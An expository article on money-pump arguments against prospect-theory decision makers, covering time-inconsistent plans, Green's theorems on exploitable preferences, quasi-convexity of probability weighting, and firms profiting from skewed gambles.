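# Money pumps against prospect-theory agents whose plans change over time

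## Prospect theory, changing plans and money pumps

Prospect theory is a model of how people choose between risky options. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992. It differs from the standard theory of rational choice mainly in assuming that people judge outcomes as gains and losses rather than as levels of wealth, and that they weight probabilities unevenly. Because of this uneven weighting, an agent can make a plan, see events unfold as the plan allowed for, and still want to do something else when the time comes to act.

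A money pump is a sequence of offers that exploits preferences like these. The agent willingly accepts each offer and ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists have argued over money pumps since the 1950s, mostly because they might show that an agent can avoid exploitation only by following the standard theory, or something close to it. That would be true if a clever enough trader could pump every agent that departs from the theory. Prospect-theory agents are a good test of this idea because their departures are large and many real people share them.

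### Expected utility and the independence axiom

The standard theory is expected utility. It values a gamble by the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of its outcomes. If a gamble pays x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its value is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

where u(x) is the utility of getting x. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, traces the rule to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 wanted to explain why people would pay only a modest sum to play a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payoff. Most economists ignored it until John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed, in the 1940s, that it follows from a few plausible-looking axioms.

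Starmer presents expected utility theory with three axioms. Ordering requires that the agent can rank any two gambles and that its rankings never run in a circle. Continuity requires that if q is better than r and r is better than s, some mixture of q and s is exactly as good as r. Independence requires that a preference between two gambles stays the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with another gamble. Independence restricts preferences the most, and most rival theories drop it.

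Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, passes on a helpful way of reading it. Someone is about to toss a coin. On tails, the agent gets a fixed gamble. On heads, it gets either A or B, whichever it named before the toss. Its answer matters only on heads, so surely it should name the one it would pick if the coin had already landed heads.

People's choices often violate expected utility theory. When offered $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000, many people take the sure money. When offered a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000, many of the same people choose the chance of $4,000. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into each option. If u(0) = 0, the first choice implies that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives 0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.2 × u(4,000), so the same person should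 prefer the 25% chance of $3,000. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, and Maurice Allais first drew attention to it in 1953.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the model the form that later work mostly uses, cumulative prospect theory. The agent starts from a reference point, the level of wealth from which it counts gains and losses. It gives each gain or loss x a value:

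v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

When α is below 1, each extra dollar gained or lost matters less the further the agent already is from the reference point. λ measures loss aversion, which is how much more heavily a loss weighs than an equal gain.

The agent also replaces probabilities with decision weights, using the function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, w(p) equals p. Lower values bend the curve so that w(p) is above p for small probabilities and below p for moderate and large ones. The model is "cumulative" because the agent applies w to the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, not to each outcome's probability separately. If a gamble pays $100 with a probability of 10% and $50 with a probability of 20%, the $100 gets a weight of w(0.10) and the $50 gets w(0.30) − w(0.10). The agent weights losses the same way, starting from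 the worst, but with a separate exponent. A gamble's value is the sum of each outcome's value times its weight. If the only possible outcomes are a gain x with probability p and nothing otherwise, that value is w(p) × v(x).

The cumulative step matters a great deal for money pumps. In the 1979 version, the agent weighted each probability separately and could prefer a stochastically dominated gamble. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of money and a better chance of reaching some level. A cumulative agent never picks the dominated gamble in a single choice, so it can only be led to a dominated result through a series of choices.

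Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose over several sessions between gambles and lists of sure amounts. From these choices they worked out each gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a student valued as much as the gamble. The median estimates were 0.88 for the exponent α, 2.25 for λ, and, for γ, 0.61 with gains and 0.69 with losses. Loss aversion also appears in the raw answers. The typical student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the gamble offered an equal chance of winning about $202.

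The students got a flat fee whatever they chose, though Tversky and Kahneman argue from other experiments that this makes little difference. The weighting curve fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%. It is less reliable closer to 0% or 100%, since people sometimes greatly overweight a tiny chance and sometimes ignore it.

The weight w(p) describes how much a chance of p affects the agent's decision. Barberis (2009), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, warns against reading it as a mistaken belief about the odds. An agent facing a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5,000 knows that the chance is one in a thousand, so teaching it probability would not change the weight.

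### A plan that reverses

A two-stage game combines the two pairs of options. In the first stage, there is a 75% chance that the game ends and the agent gets nothing. Otherwise, the agent chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. Before the game starts, planning to gamble gives the agent a 20% chance of $4,000 (0.25 × 0.80), and planning to take the sure money gives it a 25% chance of $3,000.

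With the 1992 estimates, v(4,000) is about 1,478 and v(3,000) about 1,148. The rest follows:

| When | Option | Weight | Weight × value | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage one | 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.261 | 386 | $868 |
| Before stage one | 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.291 | 334 | $737 |
| After passing | 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.607 | 898 | $2,270 |
| After passing | $3,000 for sure | 1 | 1,148 | $3,000 |

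The agent plans to gamble at first. It gets through the first stage, which it knew might happen, and now prefers the $3,000 by a wide margin. This is time inconsistency, which means ranking the same remaining options differently later, though nothing unforeseen has happened.

The agent updates its probabilities correctly, but the way it weights them makes it change its plan. By Bayes' rule, passing a stage that had a 25% chance turns 0.20 into 0.80 and 0.25 into 1. Both probabilities grow fourfold, so their ratio stays at 0.8, and an agent that weights probabilities linearly has no reason to change its mind. For the prospect-theory agent, however, the ratio of the weights falls from about 0.90 (0.261 to 0.291) to 0.61. To choose the bigger prize, it must value that prize at least 1.11 times as much as the smaller one at the start, and 1.65 times as much later on. It values the bigger prize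 1.29 times as much, so it prefers the bigger prize at the start and the smaller one later. An expected utility maximiser with the same value function would gamble on the bigger prize both times, because it would need a ratio of only 1.25 each time.

So the reversal requires both correct updating and uneven weights. It does not depend much on the exact estimates. With α held at 0.88, the same reversal appears for any γ up to about 0.9, which is close to no distortion.

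Barberis finds the same mechanism in casino gambling. A gambler who plans to win five even bets in a row has a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding, and the 1992 curve gives that chance a weight of more than three times its actual probability. After four wins, the chance of winning the fifth bet is one half, but the curve gives it a weight of only 0.42, so the gambler now underweights the win that made the plan attractive.

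The calculation relies on two assumptions. The first is that the agent treats a two-stage gamble as equivalent to the single gamble with the same overall probabilities (reduction of compound lotteries). The second is that once the agent has passed the first stage, it ignores what might have happened there (consequentialism). Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, builds on a theorem of Peter Hammond's to show that if an agent satisfies ordering, continuity and these two assumptions, its plans stay consistent in every decision problem if and only if it also satisfies independence.

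An agent that violates independence can therefore avoid the pump in some ways. It can let past risks affect its choices, an approach that Mark Machina and Edward McClennen defend. Or it can stop reducing compound gambles to single-stage ones. An agent that worked through the game one stage at a time would first value the 80% chance of $4,000 at $2,270, then value a 25% chance of $2,270 at about $558. Since $2,270 is less than $3,000, it would plan on the $3,000 from the beginning and stick to that plan. But it would value the same 20% chance of $4,000 at $558 in two stages and $868 in one, which looks like a new weakness that a trader could try to exploit.

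Some evidence suggests that people do reverse in this way. In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) used choices with real money and found violations of "timing independence", roughly the principle that people should choose the same option whether they commit to it before a risk or pick it afterwards. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) varied the history before a decision and found no sign that it affected people's choices, as consequentialism predicts. Reduction has weaker support. The experiment in *When Allais meets Ulysses* found violations of it, and the level of the probabilities played an important part in them.

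### Four ways to handle a changing mind

An agent whose preferences will shift may fail to notice this, or may deal with it in different ways. These differences only show up if the agent has an alternative to playing the game, so suppose that someone first offers it a choice between $800 in cash and a place in the game.

A naive agent picks the best plan at each moment and wrongly assumes it will carry the plan out. It plans to gamble, so it values the game at $868 and turns down the $800. But if it gets through the first stage, it takes the $3,000 instead. It has therefore given up $800 for a 25% chance of $3,000, which it would have valued at $737 at the start.

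A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan among those it will actually follow. It sees that it will take the $3,000 if it gets the chance, so it values the game at $737 and takes the $800 instead. It ends up ahead of the naive agent, but it doesn't get the $868 prospect that both agents would most like.

A precommitted agent gets it, by binding its later choices to its first plan through some outside device. It might sign a contract before the first stage that obliges it to gamble. The usual illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry retells, is Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast before they sail past the sirens. Barberis has a more homely one, the gambler who leaves the bank card at home. (Etchart-Vincent points out that writers also say "precommitment" when a sophisticated agent uses a device to help it keep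 to its second-best plan. The contract in the game is for the plan that the agent likes best.)

A resolute agent keeps to its first plan without anything external to bind it. After passing the first stage, it would prefer the $3,000 if it considered the choice afresh, but it gambles anyway because that was the plan. People disagree about whether this is strength of character or just choosing what one doesn't want.

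Lotito and Etchart-Vincent use "naive" and "myopic" to mean the same thing. Other writers reserve "myopic" for an agent that treats each choice as if it were its only one. The naive agent in the game isn't myopic in that sense, because it plans for the second stage, though it is wrong about what it will do there.

### What makes something a money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, opens with a dean who holds three job contracts and a candidate who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, the candidate pays the dean $20 to switch to C, $20 to switch to B, and $20 to switch back to A, for a total loss of $60. In a money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality, as Gustafsson defines it, an agent that violates the requirement but is otherwise rational makes a series of choices in which it pays for something it already had and could have kept for free. The agent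 must know the whole series of offers before its first choice.

A prospect-theory agent is a less obvious target for a money pump than the candidate. At any one moment its preferences contain no cycle, because it assigns each gamble a number and ranks gambles by those numbers. A cycle appears only across choices it makes at different times.

Suppose the agent owns a ticket that pays $3,000 if the agent passes the first stage. A trader announces two offers in advance. Before the first stage, the agent can swap its ticket, at no charge, for one that gives an 80% chance of $4,000 if the agent passes. If the agent passes, the trader will buy the new ticket back for $2,300 before the final draw.

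A naive agent values keeping the old ticket at $737. Swapping and then selling gives it a 25% chance of $2,300, which it values at $565. It values swapping and then gambling at $868, so it swaps. If it passes the first stage, it can take $2,300 in cash or a gamble that it now values at $2,270, so it sells. It has therefore exchanged a 25% chance of $3,000 for a 25% chance of $2,300. The trader makes $700 if the agent passes the first stage and loses nothing otherwise.

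A sophisticated agent would have kept its ticket. It would have seen that swapping leads to selling.

### Sure losses, dominated results and average losses

The naive agent's result is stochastically dominated, since the agent could have had the same chance of a bigger prize. But it is not a sure loss, which would leave the agent worse off than it started whatever happens. Three times out of four the first stage fails, and the agent gets nothing, as it would have anyway. The trader can make the loss sure by charging $1 for the first swap. The agent will still accept, because the swap is worth far more than $1 to it, and will end up $1 down if the first stage fails and $701 down if it passes.

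The weakest of these notions is an average loss, where the final result has a lower expected money value than the starting position, though the agent may still win. The ticket holder suffers an average loss, going from an expected $750 to $575. Every sure loss is a dominated result, and every dominated result is an average loss, but the converses are false. The result can also be compared with something other than the starting position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines a sure loss as following a strategy that is surely worse, by the agent's own standards, than another it could have chosen. For the tickets, the two comparisons are much the same, because the agent could have chosen to keep the original ticket.

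Insurance shows why these distinctions are needed. Tversky and Kahneman's typical student considered a 5% risk of losing $100 as bad as a certain loss of $8. Such a person would pay a $7 premium to insure against the risk, although the risk costs only $5 on average. Although the premium is certain, paying it is not a sure loss, because the buyer's starting position included the risk. If the accident happens, the buyer is $93 better off with the policy. The purchase is therefore only an average loss of $2, and the buyer never had the option of keeping the cover for free. An expected utility maximiser who dislikes risk would buy the same policy.

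The lottery player looks more foolish but is in much the same position. The typical student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, although the fitted curve, which is rough, gives only about $10. Someone like that will turn down a sure $13 for the ticket and give up $8 on average. Loss aversion lowers the price when players stake their own money. Either way, the player sometimes wins, so the result isn't dominated. Expected utility can even accommodate this taste if the utility function curves upwards over some range, an old proposal by Friedman and Savage that Barberis mentions. A preference for lottery tickets might be expensive, but a single purchase doesn't show that the buyer's preferences are incoherent.

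Losing money to someone who knows more is no sign of irrationality. If a trader watches the first stage of a gamble fail, says nothing, and sells a "25% chance of $3,000" to a passer-by for $500, the trader knows that the passer-by will lose the whole $500. Yet the purchase was sensible given what the passer-by knew, and an expected utility maximiser could easily have made it. Gustafsson therefore rules out cases in which the exploiter relies on knowledge about what will happen that the agent can't get.

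The naive agent with the tickets meets the condition as far as facts about the world go, since the trader announced both offers and the agent knew every probability. But the agent was wrong about what it would do itself. It knew it would have the chance to sell for $2,300 and was sure it would refuse. The trader knew it would accept, and one could object that this too is an information advantage. It is an odd one, though, because the agent could have predicted its choice from its own preferences, using the same arithmetic it used for everything else. Gustafsson also reports Briggs's suggestion that what matters is whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects. By that standard the naive agent has no complaint, because it failed to predict only its own behaviour.

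This limits what we can conclude from a pump against a naive agent. Gustafsson wants to criticize the structure of an agent's preferences. He finds the standard pump against cyclic preferences unconvincing because an agent that knows the whole sequence of offers can use foresight to stop it, so *Money-Pump Arguments* builds other sequences that work on agents who look ahead. If a prospect-theory agent loses only when it mispredicts its own choices, it has two faults, uneven weights and a bad forecast, and we can't tell from the loss alone which one to blame.

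## How a naive probability weighter is led to a sure loss

In 1987, Jerry Green, an economist at Harvard, worked out which preferences a trader can exploit and from which starting positions. This is more useful than an example of one agent losing money on one pair of tickets, which doesn't show much about probability weighting in general because the loss may depend on the particular prices.

At the time, economists often defended expected utility by claiming that anyone who violates the independence axiom could be induced to "make book against himself", which means accepting a series of bets that together lose money. Green (1987), in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, calls this an early, widely quoted but incorrect defence that apparently nobody wrote down. However, Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic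 Choice*, list several written versions, including one by Howard Raiffa. Green shows that the claim does hold for agents whose starting position is risky, provided the trader can observe how that risk turns out. For agents who start with a fixed sum of money, a weaker condition than independence is enough to prevent the loss.

### The outsider and the agent

In Green's model, an agent ranks probability distributions over amounts of money. Its preferences are continuous, so every gamble has a certainty equivalent, and in a single choice it never picks a dominated gamble. An outsider who knows these preferences can make the agent's risk resolve in stages that the agent observes, and at each stage can offer to exchange the remaining risk for something else.

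The agent accepts any exchange for something it currently judges at least as good as what it holds. It is naive, and it judges a staged lottery only by the overall probabilities of its final outcomes.

If the agent would have ended up with x and actually ends up with y, the outsider keeps x − y. Green considers two standards of exploitation. Under the stricter one, the outsider never loses and gains on average. Under the looser one, the agent's original distribution only has to dominate its final one, which is enough for an outsider who is risk-neutral or can repeat the procedure with many agents.

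Green proves four theorems:

| Theorem | Preferences | Starting position | Can the outsider exploit the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satisfy independence | Any | No |
| 2 | Violate independence | Some risky position whose outcome the outsider can observe | Yes |
| 3 | Quasi-convex | Any sure wealth | No |
| 4 | Not quasi-convex | Some sure wealth | Yes |

Preferences are quasi-convex if a random mixture of two gambles is never better than the better of the two.

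### Starting from a risky position

Theorem 1 follows from the arithmetic of expected utility. The expected utility of a staged lottery is the probability-weighted average of the expected utilities in its branches. When the agent accepts an exchange in one branch, that branch's expected utility stays the same or rises, and so does the average. However many exchanges the outsider proposes, the agent's final distribution has at least as much expected utility as the original. A dominated distribution would have less, so the agent can't end up with one. (It can still lose money on average, as a risk-averse buyer of insurance does.)

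The proof of Theorem 2 is a recipe for a money pump. If an agent violates independence, there are two gambles F and G that it likes equally, and a third gamble H, such that it prefers a mixture of G and H to a mixture of F and H in the same proportions. Suppose the agent starts with the mixture of F and H. The outsider then takes these steps:

1. Offer to replace F with G inside the mixture. The agent prefers the new mixture, so it will pay a small fee.
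2. Let the first stage resolve. If the agent gets H, stop.
3. If the agent gets G, offer to replace it with F. The agent likes F and G equally, so it accepts. If the outsider has trimmed G's payoffs slightly beforehand, the agent will even pay a little for F.

The agent now has what it would have had without the outsider, minus the fees. Green notes that a very similar theorem appears in Menahem Yaari's 1985 lecture *On the Role of "Dutch Books" in the Theory of Choice Under Risk*.

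### Paying to swap tickets, then paying to swap back

The common ratio reversal fits this pattern. F is $3,000 for sure, G is an 80% chance of $4,000, and H is nothing. The agent starts with a ticket that has a 25% chance of leading to F. The reversal is stronger than the proof needs. The proof only requires the agent to like F as much as G after passing the first stage, but the agent much prefers F by then, so it will pay a good deal to get it back.

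With the 1992 estimates, the agent will pay up to about $50 before the first stage to have G in place of F. That figure already treats the fee as a loss, with the full λ of 2.25. After passing, the agent values G at $2,270, so it will give up as much as $730 of the $3,000 to swap back. Suppose the outsider stays inside both limits and charges $40 for the first swap and $700 for the second:

| First stage | Probability | Original ticket pays | Agent ends with | Loss |
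|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 75% | $0 | −$40 | $40 |
| Passes | 25% | $3,000 | $2,260 | $740 |

The agent loses in both cases, by an average of $215 on a ticket with an expected payoff of $750.

Green calls the outsider's ability to observe the original risk an important and unstated part of the old argument. In this example, the outsider has to know whether the agent's own ticket has passed the first stage. If it can't find out in time, perhaps because the result stays secret for a year, it could still take over the ticket, give the agent a copy that runs on a separate draw, and make the same two swaps on the copy. The agent would face the same chances as before, and the outsider would still make $215 on average. But 18.75% of the time (0.75 × 0.25), the original would fail and the copy would pass, and the outsider would lose $2,260. The outsider could therefore no longer be sure of profiting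 from a single agent, though it could be fairly confident of an overall profit across a thousand.

### Starting from a fixed sum

An agent with money in the bank and no tickets has no existing risk for the outsider to rearrange, so the outsider has to sell the agent a risk first.

Quasi-convex preferences protect such an agent (Theorem 3). Suppose it has $100 and exchanges it for a lottery, which it must like at least as much. When the first stage resolves, the agent holds one of the pieces that made up the lottery. Under quasi-convexity, a mixture is never better than its best piece, so at least one piece is worth $100 or more to the agent. If the agent gets that piece, it will only exchange it for something at least as good, and the same reasoning applies at every later stage. Some path with positive probability therefore ends with the agent holding something it values at $100 or more,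 so the outsider can't bring it below $100 on every path. Because Green also assumes continuity and a strict preference for more money, the agent can't end up with any result that its original $100 dominates, even if it is indifferent between some options.

If an agent's preferences are not quasi-convex, it prefers some mixture of two gambles to either gamble alone, and Theorem 4 uses this to construct a pump. The agent starts with sure wealth equal to the mixture's certainty equivalent, which it will exchange for the mixture. A trader then resolves the mixing, so that the agent holds one of the two gambles, and buys that gamble for its certainty equivalent. Both gambles are worth less to the agent than the mixture was, so the agent ends up with less money than it started with, whichever gamble it gets.

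The agent is in effect paying for a coin toss, because it prefers the toss to either of the prospects the toss decides between. Green points out that an agent can also toss coins for itself, which provides a separate argument for quasi-convexity. An agent that likes mixtures could create them for free. But once the coin had landed, it would hold one of the two prospects, and if it could still choose between them, it would want to toss again.

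### Selling a mixture and buying back the pieces

A prospect-theory agent can like mixtures in this way. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that it values money linearly, has γ = 0.61, and counts every outcome as a gain. This last assumption means that it doesn't experience a price as a loss. It just compares what it could have with what it has now, counting up from zero. (An agent that counts prices as losses is harder to pump, and loss aversion needs its own treatment.)

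A 1% chance of $1,000 gets a weight of w(0.01) = 0.05527, so the agent values it at about $55.27. Now take a mixture that gives the agent this ticket with a probability of 0.7 and $55.27 in cash with a probability of 0.3. Both parts are worth the same to the agent. Overall, the mixture has a 0.7% chance of paying $1,000 and a 30% chance of paying $55.27, so the chance of getting at least $55.27 is 30.7%. With w(0.007) = 0.045156 and w(0.307) = 0.322105, its value is

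0.045156 × 1,000 + (0.322105 − 0.045156) × 55.27 = 45.156 + 15.307 ≈ 60.46

The agent will therefore pay $60.46 for a random choice between two things that it values at $55.27 each.

Mixing reduces the chance of winning $1,000 by 30% but the weight on that chance by only 18%. The chance of $1,000 therefore contributes $45.16 to the mixture's value, rather than the $38.69 it would contribute if its weight had also fallen by 30%. The cash contributes $15.31, compared with $16.58 under linear weights, but this cancels only a small part of the gain.

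The outsider sells the mixture for $60.46 and draws to see which part the agent gets. If it is the ticket, the outsider buys it back for $55.27 before the draw for the $1,000:

| Part the agent gets | Probability | Next step | Agent ends with | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of $1,000 | 70% | Agent sells the ticket for $55.27 | $55.27 | $5.19 |
| $55.27 in cash | 30% | None | $55.27 | $5.19 |

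Either way, the agent loses $5.19, which is 8.6% of what it started with. The draw for the $1,000 never takes place, and the outsider doesn't need to have $1,000 as long as it is certain that the agent will sell.

As with the ticket swap, the agent wrongly expects to keep what it buys. In fact it is paying $60.46 for a certain $55.27.

The outsider can repeat the trade with smaller stakes. Because the agent values money linearly, it will pay the same percentage premium for the mixture at any scale. If it starts with $1,000, the first round needs a ticket with a prize of about $16,540, and the agent ends that round with $914. It has about $640 after five rounds, drops below half of its starting wealth in the eighth, and has about 41% left after ten. Its wealth never reaches zero, since each round takes a fraction of what remains.

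The agent's loss doesn't depend on linear value. With the 1992 exponent of 0.88, the agent values the ticket at $37.24 and the corresponding mixture at $41.24. These prices are lower than under linear value, but the agent now loses 9.7% each round and has 36% left after ten rounds.

### Which weighting curves are safe

The example needs three amounts: $0, $55.27 and $1,000. With only two, a mixture of a 1% chance and a 5% chance of the same prize would be a chance somewhere in between, and no agent that prefers better odds would like it more than the 5% chance. So it isn't obvious how quasi-convexity, a condition on preferences, relates to the shape of w.

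One direction is easy to prove. If a gamble's possible gains are x₁ < x₂ < … and v(x₀) = 0, its value under cumulative prospect theory is the sum over k of

w(probability of getting at least xₖ) × [v(xₖ) − v(xₖ₋₁)]

Mixing two gambles averages the probabilities in this formula. If w is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as p rises, then w of an average is never more than the average of the two w's. The value of the mixture is therefore at most the average of the two gambles' values, so it can't exceed the larger one. A convex w thus gives quasi-convex preferences, and by Theorem 3 the agent is safe when it starts with sure wealth.

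A convex weighting curve that runs from 0 to 1 lies below the diagonal, so the agent gives too little weight to the chance of doing well, which economists call pessimism. A pessimistic agent places a low value on lottery tickets and dislikes facing an additional random draw before it receives its money.

The converse also holds, though it is much harder to prove. *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion* (Wakker, 1994) proves that under rank-dependent utility, preferences are quasi-convex only if w is convex. Cumulative prospect theory reduces to rank-dependent utility when every outcome is a gain.

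Wakker's proof assumes that w is strictly increasing. Wang and Wu (2024), in *Probabilistic Risk Aversion for Generalized Rank-Dependent Functions*, drop that assumption and find only one other family of quasi-convex rules. An agent in this family judges a gamble by a blend of its worst outcome and one of its quantiles, such as the median. The weighting curve in this family has jumps, so a rule with a continuous w is quasi-convex only if w is convex. The 1992 curve with γ = 0.61 is continuous and strictly increasing, so both theorems apply to it.

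The typical weighting function isn't convex, however. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, summarises the usual estimates as a curve that is concave, then convex, and crosses the diagonal at a probability of about one third. Wu and Gonzalez (1996), in *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function*, describe the same inverse-S shape in earlier studies. An agent with this curve therefore fails the condition, so there must be some sure wealth from which an outsider can pump it.

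The problem arises in the concave part of the curve, near zero. The next table repeats the calculation with linear value and different chances of winning $1,000. In each case, the mixture gives the agent the ticket with probability 0.7 and the ticket's value in cash otherwise.

| Chance of $1,000 | Value of the ticket | Value of the mixture | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $55.27 | $60.46 | 8.6% |
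| 10% | $186.30 | $193.13 | 3.5% |
| 50% | $420.64 | $411.07 | Agent won't buy |

With the 50% ticket, the agent likes the mixture less than its parts, so it won't pay extra for it. The mixing probability also matters. If the mixture contains the 1% ticket with a probability of only 0.1, the agent values it at $53.06, less than the cash. An outsider who offered random mixtures without doing the calculation would often find no buyer.

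The 10% row is the more reliable of the two that work, because all its probabilities (7%, 10% and 37%) are inside the range where the estimated curve fits well. The 1% and 0.7% chances in the first row are outside that range. Its loss of 3.5% per round is smaller than the first row's, but it still leaves the agent with about 70% of its wealth after ten rounds.

### The pessimist with a risky asset

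A convex w protects an agent only if it starts with sure wealth. Suppose a pessimist has w(p) = p² and values money linearly. It would value a ticket with a 50% chance of paying $1,000 at $250. It owns a 70% chance of getting that ticket and a 30% chance of getting $250 in cash. Although it values each of these outcomes at $250, it values the position at only $197.50 because it dislikes mixing them.

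The outsider buys the position for $198 and waits for the first draw. If the draw produces the cash, the outsider keeps it, and the agent has $198 instead of $250. If the draw produces the ticket, the outsider offers to sell it to the agent for $249, and the agent buys it because it now values the ticket at $250. The agent has sold for $198 and bought back for $249, so it ends up $51 poorer than if it had done nothing, whether or not the ticket wins.

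The long-shot buyer overpays for a mixture and sells its pieces cheaply, while the pessimist sells a mixture cheaply and overpays for a piece. Only an agent with a linear weighting function w avoids both losses, and such an agent is an expected utility maximiser.

Some other theories can give up independence but keep a weaker condition called betweenness, which Gul and Lantto recommend. Under betweenness, an agent that likes two gambles equally also likes every mixture of them equally. But Wakker shows that a rank-dependent agent satisfies betweenness only if its w is linear, so one that weights probabilities unevenly violates betweenness too.

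Green thinks the results make a strong case for quasi-convexity but only a qualified one for independence, because we can dismiss a pessimist's quasi-convex preferences only if the starting positions that make them exploitable actually occur. Most people do start with some risk, since they own something whose value is uncertain, if only a job or a house. Risks that an outsider can take over, watch resolve in stages, and sell back halfway through are rarer. Such a trade is easy to arrange with a lottery ticket but quite hard with a career.

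### What the outsider needs

Green's outsider knows the agent's preferences exactly, which no real trader does. For the long-shot pump, the outsider must set a selling price of at most $60.46 and a lower buying price of at least $55.27. Mispricing the mixture does the outsider little harm, because the agent just refuses. But if it offers too little for the ticket, the agent keeps the ticket and the outsider has a 1% chance of owing $1,000. Its profit is then no longer certain, though it still comes out ahead on average, because it has received $60.46 and expects to pay out only $10 on the ticket.

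The money pump also requires control over timing. The mixing draw must resolve first, and the outsider must be able to trade with the agent before the ticket's own draw. If both draws happen at once, the agent has bought an expensive lottery ticket that might still win, so the loss is not certain.

The agent must also reduce compound lotteries to single-stage ones, an assumption that Etchart-Vincent stresses. If it evaluated them one stage at a time, it would value the long-shot mixture at $55.27, the same as each part, and turn down the offer at $60.46.

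Trading costs could also wipe out the outsider's profit. The long-shot pump usually takes two trades per round and earns the outsider $5.19 before costs, so if each trade cost the outsider $3 in fees and effort, the pump would lose money in most rounds. Larger stakes would help with fixed costs, but not with costs that grow with the size of the trade. With the 10% ticket, the whole margin is 3.5% of the stake.

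Finally, the agent has to keep ignoring what happened last time. For the long-shot pump to run ten rounds, the agent must intend to keep its ticket, sell it, and then form the same intention again, up to ten times over. Green remarks that if people learned their preferences, they would come to regret ones like these, which would presumably disappear. That may be true, but it is less clear what would replace them. The agent could end its losses by learning to dislike mixtures, which would make its preferences quasi-convex without making it an expected utility maximiser. It could also end them while keeping its preferences, either by learning to predict its own sales or by no longer dealing with this outsider.

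In *On Money Pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally define invulnerability to money pumps and show that behaviour can meet the definition while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. An agent that has stopped losing money may therefore still not maximise expected utility.

An outsider willing to bear some risk doesn't have to mix anything, interrupt any draws or buy anything back. It can sell the agent the 1% ticket for $55.27 and let the draw go ahead, for an average profit of $45.27, almost nine times what the pump earns. The agent might win, though, so it would lose only on average.

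## Losing on average through skewed gambles

When a buyer pays $55.27 for a 1% chance of $1,000, the seller profits on average only because the buyer overweights small chances. The buyer wants the ticket when it pays and still wants it up to the draw, so the profit doesn't depend on the buyer changing its mind.

A ticket like this is a skewed gamble, with a small chance of a large gain and a large chance of a small loss. *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences* (Azevedo and Gottlieb, 2012) proves that a risk-neutral firm can earn as high an average profit as it likes by selling such gambles. The conditions for this result hold for almost all the functional forms in the literature.

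### Longer odds, higher prices

Suppose a firm sells a ticket that pays X with probability p, and keeps the average payout at a fixed amount s, so that X = s/p. The agent counts the price c as a loss. If it buys, it gains X − c with probability p and loses c otherwise. The most it will pay is the c that solves

w⁺(p) × (X − c)^α = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × c^α

where w⁺ is the weighting function for gains and w⁻ the one for losses. When p is tiny, w⁺(p) is close to p^γ, w⁻(1 − p) is close to 1, and c is negligible next to X. The price is then approximately

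c ≈ X × (p^γ / λ)^(1/α) = s × λ^(−1/α) × p^(−(1 − γ/α))

If γ is smaller than α, the exponent on p is negative, so c grows without limit as p shrinks, even though the firm still pays out only s on average. With the 1992 estimates, 1 − γ/α is about 0.307, so the price roughly quadruples each time p falls by a factor of 100. λ multiplies every price by about 0.4 but doesn't change how fast prices grow.

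The exact formula gives these prices for tickets that all pay out $100 on average:

| Chance of winning | Prize | Highest price | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10,000 | $156 | $56 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $669 | $569 |
| 1 in 1 million | $100 million | $2,758 | $2,658 |
| 1 in 100 million | $10 billion | $11,333 | $11,233 |

The agent will pay $1,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of winning about $36.3 million. The ticket is worth about $36 on average, so the firm's expected profit is about $964. If the agent didn't count the price as a loss, a prize of $14.4 million would be enough for it to pay $1,000 at the same odds.

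The firm has no best ticket to sell, because it can always offer longer odds and charge slightly less than the most the consumer would pay for the new ticket, which leaves both sides better off. Azevedo and Gottlieb conclude that with such consumers, standard models of monopoly and competition have no equilibrium and no Pareto optimal allocation, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

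### What the firm needs

The derivation requires α to be larger than γ, which isn't true of everyone. *Optimal Exit Time from Casino Gambling* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2019) derives a very similar condition and compares it with published estimates. Of the six pairs of α and γ it plots for gains, four satisfy the condition. The other two have much more sharply curved value functions. One has α = 0.5 and γ = 0.71, and dividing the chance by 100 cuts the price such a buyer will pay to about a seventh. But Prelec's weighting function rises so steeply near zero that the condition holds for any positive α, provided the function distorts probabilities at all. So the result depends on how people weight chances of one in a million. The fitted curves are unreliable there, and someone who ignores such a chance won't buy the ticket.

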